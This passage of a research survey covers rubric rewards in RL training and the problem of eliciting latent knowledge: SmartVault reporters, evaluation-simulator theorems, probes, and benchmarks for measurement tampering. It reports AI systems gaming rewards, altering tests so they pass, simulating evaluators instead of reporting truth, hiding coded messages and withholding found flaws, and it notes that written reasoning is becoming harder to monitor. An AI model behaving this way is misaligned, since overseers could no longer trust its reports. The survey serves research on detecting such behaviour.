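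Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective, because when one is dropped, the other can still reward the same trick. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further. But no form of dropout can add a missing criterion. The long answer about the seasons meets all five criteria, so it gets full marks whichever ones remain.

### Revising the rubric during training

Rezaei and colleagues add criteria as the model changes. At each step, a language model compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version and turns important differences into new criteria. For example, a rubric on testing for carbon dioxide may require only that the answer say limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant chemical detail gets full marks until the language model compares it with a more focused answer and turns the difference into a new criterion.

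Gemini 2.5 Pro graded answers to expert questions using human-written rubrics. The average score was 39.2 after training on fixed human-written rubrics and 41.5 when the rubrics grew during training. The researchers also used GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with an answer key, where accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. The answer key makes this better evidence than scores from another model, but the test has only 198 questions, so the gain is about four questions.

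Fan and Yoon's method revises both existing criteria and their weights. For the patient whose location mattered, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A revision must bring the judge's verdicts closer to those of a reference panel of models without changing the requirement. The judge also scores whether the answer contains the required content and whether evidence supports it, and the lowest score determines the credit.

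GPT-5.5 judged most of the results, but one test, PubMedQA, has answers from human experts. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 70.0% accuracy on it when trained with ordinary GRPO and 76.8% when trained with MetaRubric. Much of that gain may not come from revising rubrics, because another training algorithm, DAPO, reached 76.6% without MetaRubric's changes. The PubMedQA training rubrics also contained the experts' answers to the training questions, and developers would not have such answers for most open-ended tasks.

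Another experiment suggests that the timing of revisions matters. Fan and Yoon retrained a 4-billion-parameter model from the start on the final, revised rubric, and it scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary training on the original rubric. So better wording alone did not produce the gain. Revisions may help mainly by responding to the errors a model is making at the time, but with one run per method, this is only a plausible reading.

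### Repairing the rubric beforehand

Developers can also look for omissions in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion. If a second model confirms that the answer is seriously flawed, a third revises the rubric to catch the flaw, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. In one example, the rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that did so but placed Paris in Asia earned full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location.

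The researchers trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 prompts, using GPT-4.1 to judge quality. Repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating them. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers beat a reference model's, a 7-billion-parameter model won 28.9% of the time before training, 30.2% after training on unrepaired rubrics, and 33.6% after training on repaired ones. These figures are corrected for answer length, so the gain probably did not come from padding.

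*Rubric Armor* also reports that repaired rubrics were better at picking the preferred answer in existing pairs, although surface features partly predict the labels in some of those benchmarks. The main uncertainty is whether the flaws a language model identifies in advance are the ones that training will expose. Also revising the rubrics during training would be a sensible way to address flaws that the model missed.

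### How rubrics compare with a single score

The usual alternative to a rubric is one overall score from a judge model or a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences. That score can also be hacked. Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that training against a reward model first raises true quality and then lowers it. Choosing between a rubric and an overall score therefore means comparing two imperfect rewards.

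*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with several rewards. Its checklists are weighted lists of yes/no questions written for each prompt. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit, so its scores do not depend on a judge model.

| Training reward | IFEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
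|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 36.2 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 37.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 38.1 |
| Overall score from a judge model | 75.2 | 33.4 |

The checklist was the only reward that improved the IFEval result. It had some advantage there because it also used small programs to check items such as required keywords. On AlpacaEval, where a language model picks the better answer overall, the Skywork reward model did much better, as expected of a model trained to predict overall preferences.

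Skywork was also better at choosing between existing answers, getting 89.9% of a set of difficult chat questions right, compared with 80.7% for the checklist. But training on Skywork's scores made the model worse at following instructions. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward will work in training, when the answers change. In early runs with the checklist, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a criterion to every checklist that required a direct response.

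Rezaei and colleagues made a similar comparison using answer keys. On GPQA-Diamond, the model was 34.7% accurate before training, 34.5% after training on a judge's overall score, and 36.2% after training on fixed human-written rubrics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 79.2%, 79.1% and 79.9%. Training on rubrics gave slightly higher accuracy on both. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also reports gains on GPQA-Diamond, and reports that rubrics helped judge models of every size pick the answer people preferred and helped small judges most.

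Some of the best evidence on rubric training comes from human judgments. In *RubricRL* (2025), people chose among images from models trained with different rewards and picked the rubric-trained model's most often. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans using rubrics extracted from published papers. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared its plans with the original model's on 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model in 70% of their assessments and gave its plans an average of 7.9 out of 10, against 7.3 for the original model's. Rubric training can therefore produce improvements that people recognize, though the study did not include a model trained on a single overall score for comparison.

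Goel and colleagues noticed plans growing longer in early experiments, so they penalized any plan over 750 words. In a small experiment reported in *Autorubric* (2026), however, rubric training made answers 33% shorter while raising the average rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795. The gain in score may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best version of the model and to measure its score.

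The experts also found a weakness that the training reward did not reflect. They judged the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36% of comparisons and clearer to carry out in 44%. During training, scores for cost and effort had risen steadily when assigned by the model that supplied the reward, but had fallen when assigned by a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's falling scores correctly indicated a problem, even though a panel of leading models agreed only weakly with the experts about individual plans (0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Goel and colleagues had used Claude's scores to stop training at step 100, shortly before Claude's overall ratings began to diverge from the training reward.

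## Can training make a model report what is true rather than what the evaluator would accept?

Experts and stronger judge models can expose a faulty scoring rule only if they can tell good answers from bad ones, and for some questions no available expert or model can. For example, a model might detect a flaw in a program that the model's developers would miss, but they can reward only answers that look right to them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows even when developers can't check the answer. "Knowledge" here means information in the model's internal computation, whether or not it appears in an answer.

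### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. A program called the predictor receives the camera's video so far and a plan for operating the building's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program considers many plans and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to a person. The video could look good because the diamond is safe or because the plan puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts that picture, its computation presumably represents the trick in some form.

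The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly about scenes that would fool people.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's computation that represents the diamond's location and states that location in words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

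| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber visibly takes it | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes it and hides the theft perfectly | "No" | "Yes" | None that people could give reliably |

Both reporters fit the first two rows perfectly, no matter how many such scenes the developers collect. If people also mislabel some scenes in a predictable way, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces their mistakes. The human simulator corresponds to a model that copies a labeling rule, where the viewer's judgment is the rule and the video provides its defining features.

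### Two training strategies and their counterexamples

One proposed remedy is to get better labels by having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the scene. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits number 9. The watchers think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, see no sign of them, and conclude that the diamond is safe. A reporter that predicts the watchers' conclusion gets this scene wrong, so training should discourage it from predicting what they would conclude.

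The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a watcher who checks all 100 weaknesses. It matches the operator's labels whenever the direct translator does. It fails later, when the search program finds a plan that exploits something no person understands, such as an obscure physical effect in the camera's transistors. Giving the operator AI assistants would let the operator label more cases correctly. But Christiano and colleagues argue that assistants able to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power to train than the predictor.

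Another proposal keeps the labels but penalizes complex reporters. This might favor the direct translator, because it only needs a way to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason.

This fails if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours. A predictor that tracks individual atoms would need a long chain of definitions to get from atoms to "the diamond is in the room", and that chain could grow with the predictor. A model of human reasoning stays the same size, so beyond some point the human simulator could be the simpler reporter.

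Christiano and colleagues rejected a strategy once they found one plausible case where it would fail, so their counterexamples do not show how often the strategies would fail in practice. They were more hopeful about a penalty on computing time, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest that followed, which drew 197 proposals. Of these, 32 won prizes for surviving every counterexample already listed, but the organizers found a new counterexample for each main family of proposals. For example, several people suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers help another AI reconstruct the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn that reward by hiding a code in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon.

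### Honesty in a causal diagram

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this argument into theorems. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which each node is a quantity that can vary and each arrow shows one quantity affecting another. Nodes can be facts about the world, decisions, or rewards. An arrow from a quantity to a decision means that the agent, here the trained model, sees that quantity before deciding.

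Their main example is a model that answers questions about the weather from a station's report:

| Node | Meaning | What affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Y | Whether the sun was shining | Nothing else in the diagram |
| M₁, M₂, M₃ | Temperature, rainfall and wind in the report | Sunshine |
| Q | The question | Nothing else in the diagram |
| D | The model's answer | The report and the question |
| U | The reward | The report, the question and the answer |

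There is no arrow from sunshine to the reward because the developers have no measurement of sunshine. A quantity is a latent variable for any person or program that cannot observe it directly. Neptune's position was latent for the astronomers who calculated it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. Sunshine is latent for both the developers and the model, but a model that understands weather better may infer it more accurately from the same report.

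A robustly capable agent earns the highest average reward available and keeps doing so when conditions change. Suppose the station's wind gauge jams and always reports "no wind", while the developers check answers about wind against another station. A robustly capable agent that learns of the fault will stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements and what it knows about the climate.

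An answer y is honest if no other value of Y is more probable according to the agent's own model of the world, given what it observes:

P_agent(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_agent(Y = y′ | observations) for every other value y′.

An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee trusts an assistant who is right 99% of the time and repeats one of the assistant's rare mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truth coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. For such an agent, rewarding true answers would also reward honesty, if the developers could always recognize a true answer.

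### When the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn

Usually the developers can reward only answers that an evaluator judges to be true. In the theorems, the reward is 1 if the model's answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. A model that always gives the evaluator's best guess is called an evaluation simulator. The term includes Christiano and colleagues' human simulator, but the evaluator can also be a program or a judge model.

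The evaluator makes a learnable mistake when its most probable verdict, given what the model can see, differs from the most probable truth. By Theorem 5.1, if this happens during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. This follows because reward depends only on matching the evaluator, so the best strategy is always to give the evaluator's most probable verdict. When the evaluator makes a learnable mistake, that verdict differs from the answer the agent's own model of the world supports.

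In the weather example, suppose the evaluator calls a day sunny whenever the temperature is above 15°C. The training reports include 100 cold, dry, still days, and the sun shone on 80 of them. A model that has learned about winter weather from other sources gives sunshine a probability of 80% on such days. If it answers "sunny" every time, it will be right on 80 days but score nothing, whereas answering "not sunny" would score 100 points despite being right on only 20 days.

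Random mistakes, like random label errors, do not have this effect. If the evaluator knew the true weather but gave the wrong verdict on a random 10% of days, "sunny" would still earn the most on cold, dry, still days.

The theorem covers every robustly capable model, but "capable" here means capable of earning the training reward. A model that honestly answered "sunny" on the 100 cold days would not count as robustly capable, even if it judged the weather very well. Real training seldom reaches the exact maximum reward, so it may leave a model more honest than the reward encourages it to be. Similarly, a strong model trained briefly on a weak supervisor's labels can avoid some of the supervisor's errors.

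### When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training

Developers might respond by training only on cases where they trust the evaluator. For example, they could remove the cold, sunny days and keep only warm, sunny days and cool, wet ones. The feedback from the 15°C rule would then be correct for every training report.

Two goals still fit that feedback equally well: saying what the weather most probably was, and saying what the evaluator will say. A model pursuing either goal gives the same answers and earns the same reward on every training day. When the station reports a cold, dry, still day in the winter after training, the honest model, which pursues the first goal, answers "sunny", while the evaluation simulator, which pursues the second, answers "not sunny".

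Theorem 5.2 generalizes this. It assumes that the evaluator makes some mistakes, but none on the training cases. It also assumes that the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, the method may produce any agent that does perfectly in training. The evaluation simulator is one of those agents, so the method may produce it instead of an honest one.

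The theorem's conclusion is close to its assumption. If training can't distinguish two models, it can't guarantee which one the developers will get. The same is true of any two behaviors that coincide in training, and Friedl and colleagues prove that more general statement first. The theorem is useful mainly for showing what a solution has to change. Perfect feedback is not enough, so the method must either include correctly labeled cases where the evaluator's verdict differs from the truth, or favor the honest model in some other way.

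### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 5.2 shows that a bad outcome is possible but gives no probability for it. The theorem is consistent with a method that produces an honest model 999 times out of 1,000 and an evaluation simulator once. It matters to developers who want a guarantee, but judging the odds requires evidence about how real training behaves.

The diagrams also simplify the problem by assuming that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so that a question about sunshine means the same to both. Without that assumption, the problem is harder because an honest answer may have no clear definition. Theorem 5.1 assumes that the model's answer affects nothing except its reward, which is reasonable for a weather reporter but not for a chatbot whose advice changes what people do.

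Economists and statisticians have long known how to reward honest reports. For example, a scoring rule can make it best for weather forecasters to state the probabilities they believe. Applying such a rule requires knowing whether it rained. Friedl and colleagues point out that, unlike these forecasters, a trained model must stay honest in use, when nobody rewards its answers.

Real training methods favor some models over others, since neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Whether this favors honesty probably depends on the evaluator. The rule "above 15°C" is much simpler than any good theory of sunshine, so here training favors a model that simulates the evaluator. If an evaluator's mistakes are irregular and hard to predict, the truth may be the simpler pattern.

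Theorem 5.2 is about training that depends only on a model's behavior. An honest weather reporter and an evaluation simulator give the same answers in training but arrive at those answers differently. Developers who can read a model's internal activity might therefore be able to tell the two apart.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". For example, when a prompt with Bob's name asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model had to answer according to whether the city's longitude was above zero. The researchers trained 96 models, one for each combination of 8 language models and 12 sets of questions.

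The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take the activity of one layer of the network as input and output a score for "true" or "false". They trained them only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, where the model's own answers were unreliable. If a probe tracked the truth rather than the model's output, it would give the right answers instead of Bob's wrong ones.

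| Probe | Average AUC on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's answers, tested on Bob | 0.53 |
| Best probe trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob | 0.79 |
| Trained on correct answers, tested on Alice | 0.87 |

The best probe therefore closed about 75% of the gap between the first and last rows. It closed 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. The model still contained information about the right answer when it answered as Bob.

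The researchers also built a detector that needed no examples of Bob's behavior. It measured how far the probes' readings across all layers differed from their usual pattern on Alice's easy questions. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of 0.95.

Probes can fail in the same way as the models they read. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also what the model is about to say, so a probe could learn to predict either. Probes in the middle layers usually learned the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The wording of the questions also mattered for some methods. For one model, varying the wording reduced the share of the gap recovered by an unsupervised probe from 67% to about zero, while the share recovered by the best supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

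The experiment was also easier than the real problem in two ways. The researchers had trained every model to give the right answers as Alice, so the information was likely to be present in a usable form. And nothing in the training rewarded a model for making that information hard to find.

Later work has tried to make the test more demanding. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by reading the model's internal activity and from its answers alone, so this secret was not very well hidden.

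*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, October 2026) describes models trained to withhold software flaws they had found. Finke argues that a good test model should withhold an answer only when it predicts that its overseer does not know it, resist attempts to extract the answer, and keep the ability that gives it an advantage over the overseer. The strongest of these models resisted extraction substantially better than earlier test models while keeping the other two properties. A method that works on the quirky models may therefore fail on these.

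### The tools in late 2026

Developers now need such tools for models in ordinary use. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. Developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but newer models can do more of that reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

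Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full account of how a network works. It now gives priority to tools that could improve safety within about 18 months. Some of these tools translate a network's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar change in Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

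Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present the J++ lens as a preliminary result. This tool converts the activity of a model's middle layer into a list of words for the concepts the layer seems to represent. In their tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions.

A tool like this could show that the concept "fake diamond" is active while a model answers that the diamond is safe. That would be a good reason to investigate, but it would not prove that the answer was dishonest, since the model might have considered the possibility of a fake and ruled it out. The absence of the concept would be even weaker evidence of honesty, because the tool can miss active concepts.

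### Detecting tampered measurements

In the SmartVault, a plan might fool the camera. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied the more general problem of measurement tampering in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements so that a result looks good when it is not. For example, a program that writes code might alter the tests so that they pass.

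One of their four datasets turns the diamond story into short Python programs. Each program starts with a vault, a list that contains an object called Diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then take a few actions each, and three measurements check the vault's contents for a diamond's shine, hardness and name. In one example, the protector alters the vault so that it always reports a diamond's shine and name. The robber then replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

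The training data include 5,000 trusted programs, whose measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 10,000 have three positive measurements, but only 8,000 of those have a diamond. A detector that relied only on the measurements would therefore be wrong about a fifth of these. The task is to separate the 8,000 with a diamond from the 2,000 without one, with no true labels for either group, using the trusted programs and what a language model has already learned about code.

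The researchers' methods beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but left considerable room for improvement. The tampering was also artificial, because the researchers wrote the possible actions themselves instead of training a model that discovered them.

Another of the datasets consists of stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit and may deceive its auditors. GPT-4 wrote the stories, judged what the auditors would find, and judged whether the AI had really made the money. If GPT-4 misunderstood a plan, the same misunderstanding could affect both the measurements and the supposed truth, a weakness familiar from rule-made labels.

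### Telling the model how good its feedback is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's tendency to predict its evaluator. During training, each prompt includes a label that describes the evaluator, including its faults. When the model is used, the label describes a better evaluator that never appeared in training. If the model had learned to satisfy whichever evaluator the label described, it would give answers that the better one would accept.

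In one experiment, a user offers an answer to a sum such as 3 + 4, and a model with 7 billion parameters has to say whether it is correct. Half the users' answers are wrong. The reward depends on how suggestible the evaluator is, a number s between 0.5 and 1.5:

| User's answer | Reward for saying "correct" | Reward for saying "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
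| Wrong | s | 1 |

The label gave s as a percentage, from 33% to 100%. After training, the researchers tested the model with a label of 0%, which describes an evaluator who gives no reward for agreeing with a wrong answer. The table shows averages over nine runs for each kind of training.

| Training | Agreed with a wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
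| Labels assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The first column appears to be a share of all problems, because the untrained model's figure and its accuracy add up to 100%. That model therefore accepted nearly every wrong answer. Correct labels reduced this by more than half on average, but the runs differed greatly. In six of the nine, the model learned to follow the label, while in the other three it kept agreeing with users.

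Training without labels achieved so little because the reward did not favor an honest model over one that always agreed. Since s averages 1, accepting a wrong answer earned as much on average as rejecting it, so a model that always agreed would have earned the same total as one that was always right. The model already tended to agree before training, and it continued to do so.

The labels showed the model when agreement would be rewarded. Below 67%, where s is less than 1, rejecting wrong answers scored higher. Half of the training cases therefore rewarded the right behavior, and the test at 0% extended a trend already in the feedback. This is easier than learning honesty from evaluators who all reward the same mistake.

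The other experiment used feedback with a political slant. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on answers written from four viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative, and then tested it with the label "unbiased". A judge model rated its answers as even-handed on 64.8% of 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. Before this training, the model scored 82.0%, although it refused to answer more often. Labels prevented about 15 of the 32 percentage points lost when the model trained on the slanted data without them. The judge may have favored the style of the training answers, because it belonged to the same family of models as the one that wrote them.

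Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a label can misdescribe an evaluator, and that a model may not take a hypothetical evaluator seriously. The second problem is another form of the ambiguity in Theorem 5.2. Developers can write "this evaluator never makes mistakes" in a prompt, but if every real evaluator in training shared a blind spot, no training case would show whether the model will respond with the truth or with what those evaluators would have considered flawless.

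### What approval by the training evaluator can show

Developers sometimes cite how often an evaluator approves of a model's answers as evidence that the model is honest or aligned. If that evaluator also supplied the training reward, its approval is weak evidence of honesty. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be honest or an evaluation simulator, and the evaluator then approves 99% of its answers. On questions the evaluator judges reliably, both kinds of model would earn that approval, so the odds are still even.

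Very high approval can be evidence that a model is not reporting the truth when the evaluator is known to make mistakes. If the evaluator is wrong on 5% of yes/no questions, a model that always reported the truth would get only 95% approval, so a model with 99% approval must share most of the evaluator's mistakes.

A better test uses questions that the testers can answer and the evaluator cannot. The testers could give a program a flaw that the evaluator is unable to find, then ask the model whether the program is safe. If the model consistently reports such flaws, it is not simply simulating that evaluator. It could still be simulating a better-informed one, like the reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses of the camera. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the model reports the kinds of flaws people can plant than that it reports flaws no person would recognize.

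Probes and other internal checks can provide further evidence of whether a model is honest. But if the reward depends on a probe's reading, the probe becomes part of the evaluator, and training may favor models that produce the rewarded reading without being honest. Developers therefore have to keep some checks out of training and use them only to test the finished model.
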